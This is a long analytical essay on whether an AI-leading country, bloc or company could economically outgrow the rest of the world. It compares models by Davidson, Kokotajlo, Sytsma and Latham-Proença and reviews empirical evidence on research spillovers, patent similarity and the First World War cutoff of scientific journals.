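Hanson expects a leader's discoveries to reach its competitors soon enough to keep them from falling far behind. Yudkowsky thinks it more likely that most of those discoveries would stay inside one system. A third view is that either could happen, depending on whether followers copy faster than the leader's advantage compounds. Even an AI system that did all its own research might not outgrow its competitors, because they could copy the results.

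### When a lead widens

A short calculation makes the comparison exact. (It is an original illustration, not part of any of the models below.) Suppose that a leader and a follower both do all their research with machines, as the AI system did in the earlier calculation. The leader's ideas then grow at the rate

g = kA^ε,

where A is the stock of ideas, k is a constant that includes computing power, and ε is the feedback exponent, λ + φ − 1.

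The follower has the same computing power and slightly fewer ideas. A leader with 1 per cent more ideas has a growth rate about ε per cent higher, so research alone widens a small lead at the rate εg. Meanwhile the follower copies. Let the diffusion rate, d, be the fraction of the remaining gap that it closes by copying each year. Then

growth rate of a small lead = εg − d.

The lead widens only if εg is greater than d. With ε = 0.5 and d = 0.5 a year, g must exceed 100 per cent a year, a rate at which ideas double about every eight months. The table also shows a follower that only copies.

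| Leader's growth per year | Small lead over a follower that does research and copies | Level of a follower that only copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Halves in 1.4 years | 96% of the leader's |
| 50% | Halves in 2.8 years | 50% |
| 100% | Stays the same | 33% |
| 300% | Doubles in 0.7 years | 14% |

Each row uses a constant, continuously compounded growth rate. At any steady rate, the pure copier settles at a fixed fraction of the leader's level. That fraction shrinks toward zero only if the leader's growth keeps accelerating.

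Fast growth does not protect a lead if ε is zero or below, because the follower then gains from copying and loses nothing in research. The estimates given earlier put ε at 0.8 for computer chips and −2 for the whole economy, so fast growth could protect a lead in some fields but not others.

A lead won while growth is slow is also unlikely to last, because growth in the example takes 98 years to rise from 2 per cent to 100 per cent a year, and copying would remove the lead long before then. The important lead is the one held when growth passes the threshold. Growth would then reach 1,000 per cent a year in only 1.8 years, and a lead of 5 per cent would widen to roughly 20 per cent in that time.

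These figures compare agents of equal size. If the followers pool their work and have three times the leader's research capacity, the leader needs nine times their stock of ideas to match their growth, even if they copy nothing. Size is therefore central to arguments about whether one country could outgrow the rest.

### Why a larger economy might grow faster

Tom Davidson makes such an argument in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He calls his conclusions speculative and considers only what is economically possible, leaving out war.

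Countries have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, their relative size stays the same. Davidson thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) could end this pattern. He takes AGI to include machines that do physical as well as mental work. A country could then use its output to build more machine workers, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

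He illustrates the effect with a hyperbolic growth curve:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y is a country's output, Y₀ is its output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate on this curve is kY, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. (It is the equation for g with output in place of ideas and ε = 1.) Suppose one country produces 100 units and grows at 3 per cent a year, while another produces 50 and grows at 1.5 per cent. After 30 years they produce 1,000 and 91 units, and the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 11.

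The lead can also be measured in years. At 3 per cent growth, a country whose economy is 50 per cent larger is about 14 years ahead. If both countries follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade extensively grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can pull away. With a majority, it could refuse to trade and still outgrow the others, which would give it a strong position in negotiations.

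He thinks a country that led in AI might come to produce more than half of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar gain relative to everyone else would take the United States from 25 per cent to about 72 per cent. But the precedent is weak, because Britain's rise took four centuries and ended at about 8 per cent of world output. It shows that a small economy can greatly increase its share, not that a large one can take over most of the world's production.

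A bloc has an easier task. On Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 per cent of world output, a majority the others would lose if Canada left.

No country can make everything it needs, either. The Dutch company ASML makes machines essential for producing advanced chips, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that had 60 per cent of world output would still have 60 per cent, and if economies were doubling every year or even every week, it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

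This reasoning assumes that the loss is about equal on both sides. If the leader's output fell from 60 units to 20 while the rest of the world's fell only from 40 to 20, the leader would lose its majority. Which side would lose more depends on who holds the knowledge and equipment that are hardest to replace, which can't be inferred from each side's total output.

### What it would take to stop copying

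Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Like Yudkowsky, he points to countries such as China that grew quickly by adopting existing technologies. Competitors could similarly copy an AI leader by training their systems on the answers of any system it sold access to, and by taking apart any robot it exported. Even an announcement can help them. Davidson thinks OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to reproduce when it published a graph showing that o1 did better with more computing time per question.

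A government could try to block this, but its own companies would work against it. Suppose an American company sells an advanced robot to a German manufacturer. Both gain from the sale, and German engineers also learn how to make robots. The loss of the American lead doesn't reduce the seller's profit on the sale, so the company has no reason to refuse. The government would have to ban many profitable sales, or make foreign buyers pay for the knowledge they gain as well as the product.

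Davidson expects very strong pressure to sell, because AI would be worth most in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. American AI systems might direct workers in German factories to build better robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany. A single company that controlled the AI systems might keep most of the profit, while competition between several might leave more for the factory owners, but the new machines would be in Germany either way.

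He concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to block diffusion. In terms of the condition above, it would have to hold d down while g rose. He thinks this might happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to control the economy, or if the United States and its allies extended their existing controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China could do the same if China were ahead. He is unsure whether diffusion would keep such a bloc below 90 per cent of world output.

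Members of a bloc might also worry about the precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may prefer to leave no one behind. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could overcome this worry. He also thinks a single country need not worry, because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

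Even a very large lead might not last. When technology approaches its limits, the leader slows down and others catch up by copying, because εg falls while d does not. Forethought's essay suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output that took 90 per cent of the solar system's resources would keep its share after losing its technological lead. It is less clear whether the country could take more than its share, and others would have strong reasons to resist.

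### One company against the world

The essay's appendix discusses whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would have an advantage over a country because it can coordinate its decisions and avoid any sale that would help others catch up. But it would start with far less physical capital.

In Davidson's scenario, the company first gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI, for instance by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then need to own more factories, machines and other productive capital than the rest of the world combined before a competitor matched its AI. The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion, so the company could not simply buy a majority.

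It would have to build capital that reproduces itself. If it began with $1 trillion and had nine months, it would need to double its stock every month to pass the rest of the world:

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion.

Davidson estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI arrived. At that pace, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later decided that the doubling time should be measured after a further burst of improvement in AI software, when machines might multiply much faster. This made the scenario seem more plausible to him, though still unlikely.

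The calculation favors the company by holding the rest of the world's capital at $400 trillion throughout. But it treats all capital as equally useful, which may understate the company's chances, since much of the world's capital is buildings that do not help make robots. Governments would have months to notice and intervene, so the company would need to avoid interference as well as build quickly.

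### If leaks run at human speed

Kokotajlo thinks Davidson overestimates how fast ideas would spread, because people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If an AI-run economy made progress 100 times as fast as usual, its competitors would still need about as long as before to buy a new product, study it and set up a factory to make it.

Suppose that copying a product takes two years. If the leader's technology improves by 2 per cent a year, the leader's products are about 4 per cent better than the copy when it appears. If it improves by 200 per cent a year, compounded continuously, they are about 55 times as good as the copy.

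Kokotajlo also expects fewer leaks once AI systems do all the sensitive research, because no human employee would know enough to give much away and no foreign spy could get a job among the researchers. He thinks the leader's AI systems would be better at defending computers than the follower's would be at breaking into them. He therefore argues that a company or small country with a lead of a few months might outgrow everyone else, provided others did not attack or blockade it.

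Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying as well as invention. A follower's AI systems could start with the finished product, or at least with some clues about how it worked, which should be easier than designing it from nothing. It turned out that Kokotajlo had been thinking of followers with human engineers, while Davidson had been thinking of followers whose engineers had AI systems nearly as good as the leader's.

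The diffusion condition shows how much depends on this. If d stays the same while growth accelerates, εg eventually overtakes it whenever ε is above zero. If d instead rises in proportion to growth, so that d = mg for some constant m, then

growth rate of a small lead = (ε − m)g.

The lead now widens only if ε is greater than m, however fast the economy grows. If followers close half of the gap each year when growth is 2 per cent, m is 25, which is far above any estimate of ε given here. Faster growth would then close the gap sooner.

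Copying may speed up, but by less than growth does. If d rises with the square root of g from the same starting point, the threshold in the earlier example rises from 100 to 5,000 per cent a year, a rate at which ideas double about every five days. Even a modest improvement in copying could therefore raise the growth rate at which a leader pulls away, perhaps beyond what physical production allows.

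A large gap in AI ability could still keep d low. Davidson estimated that in a very fast scenario, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having about a thousand times as many researchers, thinking four times as fast. He accepted that a follower whose AI systems were six months behind might then copy too slowly to keep up. But he expected the burst of software progress to end eventually, after which followers would have similar AI systems. They could catch up if factories and robots took many more years to multiply. Kokotajlo expected the leader to have more than half of the useful capital by then.

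So how quickly factories can multiply matters as much as how quickly engineers can copy. Computing power matters too. Kokotajlo first imagined Israel outgrowing the rest of the world with a six-month lead and 5 per cent of the world's computing power, but withdrew the example because the United States, with more than ten times Israel's share, would catch up quickly.

### Simulating a contest between two blocs

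In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, modelled a contest between a leading bloc and a following one. He uses the title phrase to describe an early lead that reinforces itself, so that the gap keeps widening and the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter unless a large outside shock intervenes.

The model follows the gap between the blocs in three things: the quality of their AI technology (x), how widely they use it (z) and how much hardware they have to run it (h). All gaps are in logarithms, so a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. After any temporary head start has ended, the gaps change as follows:

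dx/dt = ax + β × (the smaller of z and h)

dz/dt = bz + ρx − τ × (z − h, if positive)

dh/dt = ch + μy

The letters a, b and c, which Sytsma writes as λ with different subscripts, give each gap's tendency to grow or shrink by itself. Wide use of AI produces experience that improves the technology, with strength β, and better AI encourages wider use, with strength ρ. A shortage of hardware holds back use, with strength τ. The income gap, y, depends on technology, use and capital, and μ measures how much of a higher income goes into extra hardware.

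Sytsma examines four cases that differ in whether investment responds quickly or slowly and whether hardware limits the use of AI. The last column gives the conditions for a small gap to close.

| Investment | Hardware | The gap closes if |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Plentiful | a + b < 0 and ab > βρ |
| Slow | Plentiful | The same conditions hold |
| Fast | Scarce | b < τ, a + c + μ < 0 and a(c + μ) > βμ |
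| Slow | Scarce | b < τ, and the gaps in technology, hardware and capital together die away |

A lead can therefore widen even when copying steadily erodes each advantage. Suppose that hardware is plentiful and that the gaps in technology and use would each shrink by about 20 per cent a year if left alone, so ab = 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.9, βρ is 0.81, which is greater than ab. The gap then widens because better technology brings wider use, which in turn improves the technology. Scarce hardware limits this loop but creates another, in which the leader spends its higher income on hardware that the follower cannot afford.

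The term a corresponds to εg − d in the earlier illustration, but Sytsma holds it constant for the whole 20 years of each simulation, whereas εg rises as growth accelerates. His model therefore cannot represent a contest in which followers catch up at first and the leader later pulls away.

### How often the simulated gap widens

Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges: −0.30 to 0.50 for a, and 0 to 1 for β and ρ. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The table gives the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

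| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens, but to less than 100-fold in income | Gap reaches 100-fold within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start has little effect on whether the gap widens, but it makes a very large gap more likely. To reach a 100-fold gap in 20 years, the leader must gain about 26 per cent a year on the follower. In the runs where the gap widened to less than 100-fold, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's. The model counts these runs as divergence, but a lead of that size is far short of outgrowing the world.

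The shares depend heavily on the range chosen for a, which accounts for most of the divergence. Within Sytsma's ranges, the gap always widens when a is above zero, and 62.5 per cent of the range for a lies above zero. Roughly half the runs with a below zero also diverged, which is better evidence for the loops between technology, use and hardware. But those loops rarely produced extreme results, since a was above zero in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap.

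The top of the range rests on a chain of assumptions. AI software now improves at a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year, and Sytsma supposes that automated research would make this four times as fast. He then assumes that half of the extra progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage survives copying:

1.4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.5.

He has no measurement for the final quarter. If only 5 per cent of the advantage survived, the top of the range would be about 0.1, and only a quarter of the range would lie above zero. The bottom of the range, a = −0.30, may also be too high, because it implies that a technological lead takes 2.3 years to halve, and followers might copy AI faster than that. The simulations are therefore more useful for showing how a lead could reinforce itself than for estimating how likely this is.

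Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts after the leader's income reaches five times its own. A medium-strength package of measures that slowed the leader's research and its supply of hardware prevented a 100-fold gap in 67.5 per cent of the cases where a was below zero, but in only 6.2 per cent where a was above zero. Earlier action worked better. If a technological lead widens by itself, a follower that waits for proof of this may have few effective options left.

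The model leaves out trade between the blocs, new alliances and most political responses, and it assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. Its equations are also linear, so the force that closes a gap grows only in proportion to the gap. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, a gap that widens forever in the model might settle at a large but finite size. But a follower far behind might instead struggle to copy at all, as in Lucas and Moll's second model, and then a lead that would close while it was small could widen once it was large.

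### A fixed delay

In *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026), Rafael Latham-Proença of the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving models a follower economy that eventually adopts everything, but late. In the model, an economy is a long list of tasks, and firms automate each task when machines become cheaper than people. Poorer countries automate later because their wages are lower and machines cost more to finance, power and maintain there.

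If the cost of machines halves every H years, the delay is

D = H × log₂(R),

where R is how many times less favourable the cost of machines relative to labour is in the poorer country. With R = 10 and H = 3, the delay is about ten years. Latham-Proença checks this against the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri's figures on how 25 technologies spread. These imply that slow adopters got the internet about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones about eight years after. He adds a few years because poorer countries also use new technologies less intensively once they arrive.

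In the main scenario, growth in the leading economies rises from 2 per cent to 18 per cent a year over 15 years, and poorer countries receive the same boost ten years later. The cost of the delay is the ratio between what a poorer country would earn without it and what it does earn. When both paths have received the full boost, this ratio is

e^(BD) = e^(0.16 × 10) = 4.95,

where B is the final boost to growth. A delay of five years would give a ratio of about 2.2, and one of 20 years about 25. The ratio stops rising after year 25 in the main scenario, because both paths then grow at the same rate. A fixed delay therefore produces a large but limited gap, unless growth continues to accelerate.

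This delay, unlike d, could persist even if ideas spread instantly. A poor country may know exactly how to use a robot and still find that a worker costs less. The gap would still open because the benefits would come through machines that somebody has to buy, so a leader could stay ahead without keeping its ideas secret.

The model also bears on Kokotajlo's claim about human speed, because in Latham-Proença's equations faster progress in machines shortens the delay and the whole transition by the same proportion. If costs fell twice as fast, the delay would drop from ten years to five. Since final growth would still be 18 per cent, the gap would shrink from 4.95 to about 2.2. This resembles the case where d rises in proportion to g. But this result assumes that the delay consists only of waiting for machines to become cheap enough. If a country also has to build power stations and train engineers,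 part of the delay will not shrink, and a faster transition could leave it further behind.

Latham-Proença considers four possible futures after the transition. If high growth continues everywhere, the gap between leaders and followers stays the same. If the boost fades, followers eventually close the gap, and if growth keeps accelerating, the gap keeps widening. Followers could also outgrow the leaders while growth was still high, but only if that growth came mainly from ideas they could copy for free. His model does not determine which of these would happen, and it leaves out trade, investment between countries and ownership of the machines.

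## How much of productivity growth rests on other people's ideas

Hanson and Davidson both expect innovators to gain a great deal from other people's research. Economists have estimated such gains for firms, countries and individual inventors, and found them to be large. But the estimates mostly measure how much people have benefited from outside ideas, and are much less informative about what those people could have invented without those ideas.

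### Firms with similar technology but different customers

One company's research can help or hurt other companies. If a company develops a better battery, engineers elsewhere may learn from it, while makers of competing batteries may lose customers. An economist who simply compared firms' sales with other firms' research would measure both effects together and so underestimate the learning.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, separated the effects of spillovers and rivalry by measuring how close American firms were in technology and, independently, in what they sold. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with 1,985 listed firms and data up to 2015, except for the patent data, which end in 2006.

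Technological closeness comes from the classes into which the patent office sorts patents. Let Tᵢ be the list of firm i's patent shares across 426 classes. The closeness of firms i and j is

TECHᵢⱼ = (Tᵢ · Tⱼ) / (|Tᵢ| |Tⱼ|).

It equals 1 when both firms divide their patents among classes in the same proportions, and 0 when they have no class in common. If one firm has half its patents in batteries and half in motors, and another has all of its patents in batteries, their closeness is 0.71. The outside research from which firm i can learn is then

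pool for firm i = sum over all other firms j of (TECHᵢⱼ × Gⱼ),

where Gⱼ is firm j's accumulated research, measured by its spending. The same calculation with sales in different industries, instead of patents in different classes, gives the pool of research by competitors. The method works because some firms are close in only one respect. A maker of hearing aids and a maker of headphones, for example, might use similar technology but have few customers in common.

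Firms with similar technology might also do well together without learning from one another. If demand for phones booms, phone companies will sell more and spend more on research at the same time. Lucking and colleagues therefore used changes in state and federal tax credits for research. When a state introduces a credit, firms whose inventors live there have a reason to do more research that is unrelated to demand for their products. If other firms with similar technology then become more productive, learning is a more likely explanation than a boom in demand.

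The table converts their estimates into the effect of a 10 per cent increase in other firms' research. Patents are weighted by how often later patents cite them.

| Whose research rises by 10% | Firm's market value relative to its capital | Firm's patents | Firm's sales from the same labour and capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologically similar firms | +3.1% | +2.7% | +2.3% |
| Technologically similar firms, using tax changes | +1.0% | +2.6% | +2.8% |
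| Competitors | −0.8% | −0.8% | No clear effect |

The effect on market value falls by two thirds when the estimate relies on tax changes, probably because booms had raised both share prices and research. The effects on patents and sales barely change, so they are better evidence of learning.

Firms may have paid for some of this learning, however. Their accounts do not usually show what they paid to license other companies' technology. Lucking and colleagues measured sales without subtracting these payments, so they may have counted some purchased knowledge as a spillover. They also located firms by their patents, which leaves out firms that never patent and captures little of the learning in areas such as management.

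Bloom and colleagues found that research by smaller firms brought less benefit to society, because small firms tend to work in technological niches. Few other firms work on similar technology, so a firm in a niche also has less outside research to learn from. An average for all firms may therefore overstate how much a specialised project depends on others' research.

### Where the benefits of research go

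Lucking and colleagues used these estimates to calculate the return on an extra dollar of research, for society and for the firm that pays:

social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7 per cent

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6 per cent.

The median firm's sales are 2.345 times the value of its accumulated research. A 1 per cent increase in a firm's own research raises its output by 0.015 per cent, and the same increase in research by similar firms raises it by 0.231 per cent. A 1 per cent increase in its own research also raises the firm's sales by 0.043 per cent by taking them from competitors, which benefits the firm but not society.

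The share of the net benefit that goes to others is therefore

(57.7 − 13.6) / 57.7 = 76 per cent.

In the 2013 study, the social return is 55.0 per cent and the private return is 20.7 per cent, so 62 per cent of the social return goes to others. This share and the later study's are both net of what competitors lose. Without that deduction, other firms produce 94 per cent of the extra output in the later study (0.231 out of 0.246).

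Nordhaus estimated that producers keep 2.2 per cent of the gains from innovation, far below the 24 per cent implied here. But he included gains to consumers, whereas the firm-level figures cover gains to other producers.

The 76 per cent describes where the benefits of research go, so it doesn't show that three quarters of innovation needs other people. If a cheesemaker develops a new culture without any help and every dairy in the valley copies it, most of its value goes to others. A drug company that builds entirely on published research may still keep most of the value of its product if it has a strong patent.

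Lucking and colleagues simplified the calculation by treating all firms as identical, so each firm benefits from the others' research as much as they benefit from its own. On that assumption, if every firm increased its research by 1 per cent, 94 per cent of each firm's gain in output would come from the other firms' research. This strongly supports the claim that producers use mostly other people's ideas.

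The patent estimates are a closer measure of what a firm needs in order to invent than the output estimates are. For output, outside research has about sixteen times the effect of a firm's own research, but for patents less than twice. The patent estimates imply that halving the pool of outside research would seriously reduce a firm's inventing but not stop it. Its patents would fall by about 18 per cent at first, and by perhaps a third once lower patenting in one year had reduced patenting in later years.

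We cannot infer from the estimates what would happen with no outside research. The equation uses logarithms, so it predicts that patents would fall to zero if the pool of outside research did. That prediction comes from the form of the equation, since no firm in the data was close to that isolated.

The split between private and social returns also depends on the size of the firm. If a company bought firms that did half of the research in its pool, it would receive about 53 per cent of the benefit of each dollar of research instead of 6 per cent, even though ideas spread as before. These figures leave aside sales taken from competitors. A large enough company could therefore depend heavily on shared knowledge and still keep much of the benefit of its research.

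### How much growth comes from research

An extra dollar of research can bring a high return even if research does not cause most productivity growth. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, breaks down US productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. Output per hour grew by about 1.9 per cent a year, of which total factor productivity contributed about 0.8 percentage points. Official estimates attribute only 0.2 points to privately funded research. Epoch AI adds a similar amount for public research, so private and public research together account for about half of total factor productivity growth and a fifth of growth in output per hour.

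The other half of total factor productivity growth includes better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge. These differ in how much they depend on other people's ideas. A shop manager who copies a competitor's stock control is using someone else's idea, but a welder who gets faster with practice may not be. The breakdown therefore doesn't measure how much growth came from other people's ideas.

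It is also hard to reconcile with the firm-level estimates. If accumulated research grew by 4 per cent a year, the combined effect of 0.246 would add about 1 percentage point to annual growth. That is five times the official figure for private research and more than all the growth in total factor productivity.

The firm-level estimates are probably too high for the whole economy, because they come from listed companies that patent. A hairdresser gains much less from research on computer chips than a phone company does. But the official figure may be too low if it misses benefits that spread beyond the firm that paid for the research. Epoch AI acknowledges that such benefits could make research look less important than it is, but doubts they could explain most of the gap.

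Epoch AI uses the breakdown to argue that AI will create more value by doing ordinary work across the economy than by doing research. It accepts that fully automating research would still add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. A company with an advantage only in research might therefore grow quickly, but research has so far contributed a fairly small part of productivity growth.

### Countries that use more ideas than they invent

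Countries, like firms, can grow by using ideas from elsewhere. *Innovation, Spillovers and Economic Geography* (Gaspar and Osawa, 2025) cites the economist Wolfgang Keller's 2002 finding that foreign research, embodied in traded goods, accounts for a significant share of productivity growth. Such gains may come from buying better goods rather than learning, so they need not be true spillovers in Griliches's sense.

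Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (*Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, 2026) used language models to extract 54,079 innovations from Wikipedia articles and record when and where each first worked. Over the last three centuries, one or two countries with less than a tenth of the world's people produced half of all innovations. Relative to the average, innovations per person varied more than twice as much between countries as income per person did.

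Countries also reached similar incomes with very different amounts of innovation. Canada, Belgium and Spain became rich with few innovations of their own. Between about 1950 and 2000, income per person rose roughly elevenfold in Japan and sixfold in China, although neither produced many innovations per person.

Buera and colleagues then found that innovation in the leading country predicted growth elsewhere over the following ten years. This link was stronger in the twentieth century, while a country's own innovation became a weaker predictor of its growth. The poorest countries gained less from the leader's innovations than the richest did.

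But the leader's innovation is the same number for every other country in a given year, so the test cannot separate its effect from that of anything else that helped all countries that year, such as the end of a war. The innovation count also gives a minor tool the same weight as the transistor if both have their own Wikipedia articles. Still, it agrees fairly well with patent counts across countries, and English-speaking countries do not generally have unusually many Wikipedia entries for the number of patents they hold.

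To work out how much countries depended on foreign ideas, Buera and colleagues fitted a model to data from 63 countries between 1500 and 1999. They took its treatment of delay from a 1999 model by Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum, in which ideas reach other countries at random times. The chance that an idea has arrived after k years is

1 − (1 − φ)^k,

where φ is the chance of arrival in any one year. (This φ is unrelated to the stock exponent.) With φ = 0.1, another country has about a 65 per cent chance of having the idea after ten years and a 96 per cent chance after thirty.

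The model has separate delays for using foreign ideas in production and in research, so it distinguishes needing other people's ideas to become rich from needing them to invent. By 1900, differences in the production delay explained nearly nine tenths of the variation in income per person. Differences in the research delay mattered less for most of the period, but explained about half of the variation in innovation during the twentieth century.

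In the model, Britain and the United States became leaders mainly because their own research was unusually productive, not because their inventors had unusually easy access to foreign ideas. Foreign ideas contributed more to their lead in the modern era, when ideas were more numerous and travelled faster. This is some evidence against the view that a leader must depend on a steady flow of ideas from abroad.

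This is weaker evidence about a leader that is a single company. In the model, ideas spread throughout a country after one period, so British inventors could learn from one another even when they learned little from France. Buera and colleagues also think innovation is concentrated partly because people are more creative near others doing similar work. They found that mathematics and literature were also far more concentrated than population or output. The concentration of innovation in a few countries may therefore reflect how much inventors depend on their neighbours.

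### Inventors and their neighbours

Patents cite earlier patents, so economists can use citations to trace where ideas went. According to Gaspar and Osawa, a 1993 citation study by Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson helped show that knowledge flows weaken quickly with distance. Later research found that the internet increased citations between distant places and that inventors carried knowledge with them when they moved.

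Patent citations are weak evidence that inventors learned from earlier patents, because examiners and lawyers add some of them and the inventor may never have seen the earlier patent. Local citations are also common wherever an industry is concentrated. Car engineers in Detroit would often cite one another even if they learned everything from journals, because so many car engineers work there.

Researchers try to correct for this by comparing each citing patent with a similar patent that does not cite the same work. If the citing patents come from the original inventor's city more often than the comparison patents, distance appears to matter. But the result depends on how closely the two patents match. One technology class might include both brakes and headlights, with brake makers in one city and headlight makers in another. Researchers who compared a brake patent with a headlight patent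 could mistake this specialisation for learning between neighbours.

*Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural language model instead of such classes to measure how similar inventions are, comparing the legal claims in more than 11 million American patents issued between 1836 and 2023. Average similarity fell by about 1.5 standard deviations between 1836 and 1980, and more slowly afterwards. It fell within technology classes as well as between them, so inventors entering new fields cannot account for all of the change.

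The result depends heavily on the method. A common alternative, which compares the words that patents share, shows similarity rising by about the same amount. But it would give a low similarity score to an old patent for a "velocipede" and a modern one for a "bicycle". Ganguli and colleagues tested the methods against officials' rulings that separate inventors had made the same invention, and against people's judgements of historical patents. The neural model did considerably better on both tests, so its result is more credible.

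Records of competing patent claims support the same conclusion. In 1876 Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for telephone patents on the same day. The patent office called such competing claims interferences, and in the nineteenth century they involved up to one in twenty patents. By 2014 the rate had fallen by more than 98 per cent. Changes in patent rules may explain part of the decline, but the rate fell for over 150 years under several sets of rules.

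Ganguli and colleagues explain this with a model in which inventors choose positions around a circle of possible ideas. As it becomes more expensive to reach the frontier of knowledge, inventors move further apart so that each can serve more customers. The benefit that an inventor gets from neighbours is

spillover = β(1 − d/λ)q,

where q is the quality that neighbours add through their own research, β is the strength of spillovers, d is the distance between neighbours and λ is the distance at which learning stops. If d rises from a quarter of λ to half of it, the spillover from neighbours of the same quality falls by a third.

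They attribute about 40 per cent of the long-run fall in American research productivity to this spacing. The figure depends on the model, so it is much less certain than the fall in similarity. If the model is right, part of the decline that Jones attributes to ideas becoming harder to find comes from inventors helping one another less.

Firm-level estimates show no clear sign of such a weakening in recent decades. Lucking and colleagues put the social return to research at 64 per cent in 1985 and 61 per cent in 2015, while the private return rose from 15 to 18 per cent. They describe both as broadly stable. Ganguli and colleagues note that the ratio of social to private returns fell from 4.3 to 3.4, which fits their model. But an earlier version of the firm-level study, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* by Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, reported that the ratio had risen from 3 to 4. These changes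 are too small and too sensitive to method to show a trend. Most of the fall in similarity came before 1980, so the two sets of evidence also cover different periods.

If inventors are further apart, isolation would do less harm, because each researcher already learns little from others. The distance might also help a secretive group. The earlier calculation of such a group's lead assumed that outsiders never made its discoveries themselves, which seemed too generous. If inventors now rarely arrive at the same invention at the same time, that assumption is less unrealistic than in Bell's day. However, interferences count only inventions with competing claims at about the same time, so they don't rule out outsiders finding the group's ideas a few years later.

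## What happens when the flow of knowledge is cut or opened

The companies in the firm-level estimates always had plenty of outside research to learn from. Events that suddenly cut people off from others' ideas, or give them access to new ones, better test claim 2, that finding new ideas requires continuing contact with others. If contact matters, people who lose it should invent less than similar people who keep it.

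Events that cut or open the flow of knowledge can change people's access to published ideas, their personal contact with each other, or the number of minds working on a problem. People lose access when a library cancels a journal, and they lose contact when a colleague who used to spot their mistakes moves abroad. An agent that can read everything already has the published ideas, so evidence about access does little to show whether it would need other people. Evidence about contact and the number of minds is more useful.

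### Enemy journals

Before 1914, scientists from rival countries read one another's journals and met at the same conferences. The First World War ended most of this, and Allied scientists then boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used library stamps to measure how long foreign journals took to reach Harvard after publication. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

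The share of scientists' references that went to recent work from enemy countries fell by about 85 per cent, relative to references to work from their own country. References to enemy papers from before the war did not fall in the same way, so patriotism probably does not explain the drop. Most scientists had probably not heard of the newer work.

To measure the effect on output, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied on the best research from the enemy camp, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had relied on research from home, such as American biology. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who lost access to the best foreign work also produced less Nobel-nominated research and coined fewer of the scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

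The war disrupted science in many other ways, but most would have affected biologists too. The result also holds without the chemists, many of whom worked on weapons. Scientists who relied on foreign research were no more likely to die than others.

A small part of the literature accounted for much of the damage. Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1 per cent of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. Output also fell 5 to 15 times as much among scientists of above-median productivity as among the rest. These are absolute losses, which makes them weaker evidence than they seem against Lucas and Moll's model, where the best have least to learn. If the upper half published ten times as many papers as the lower half, the same percentage loss would mean losing ten times as many papers. Leading scientists clearly needed other people's work,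 but perhaps no more than anyone else did.

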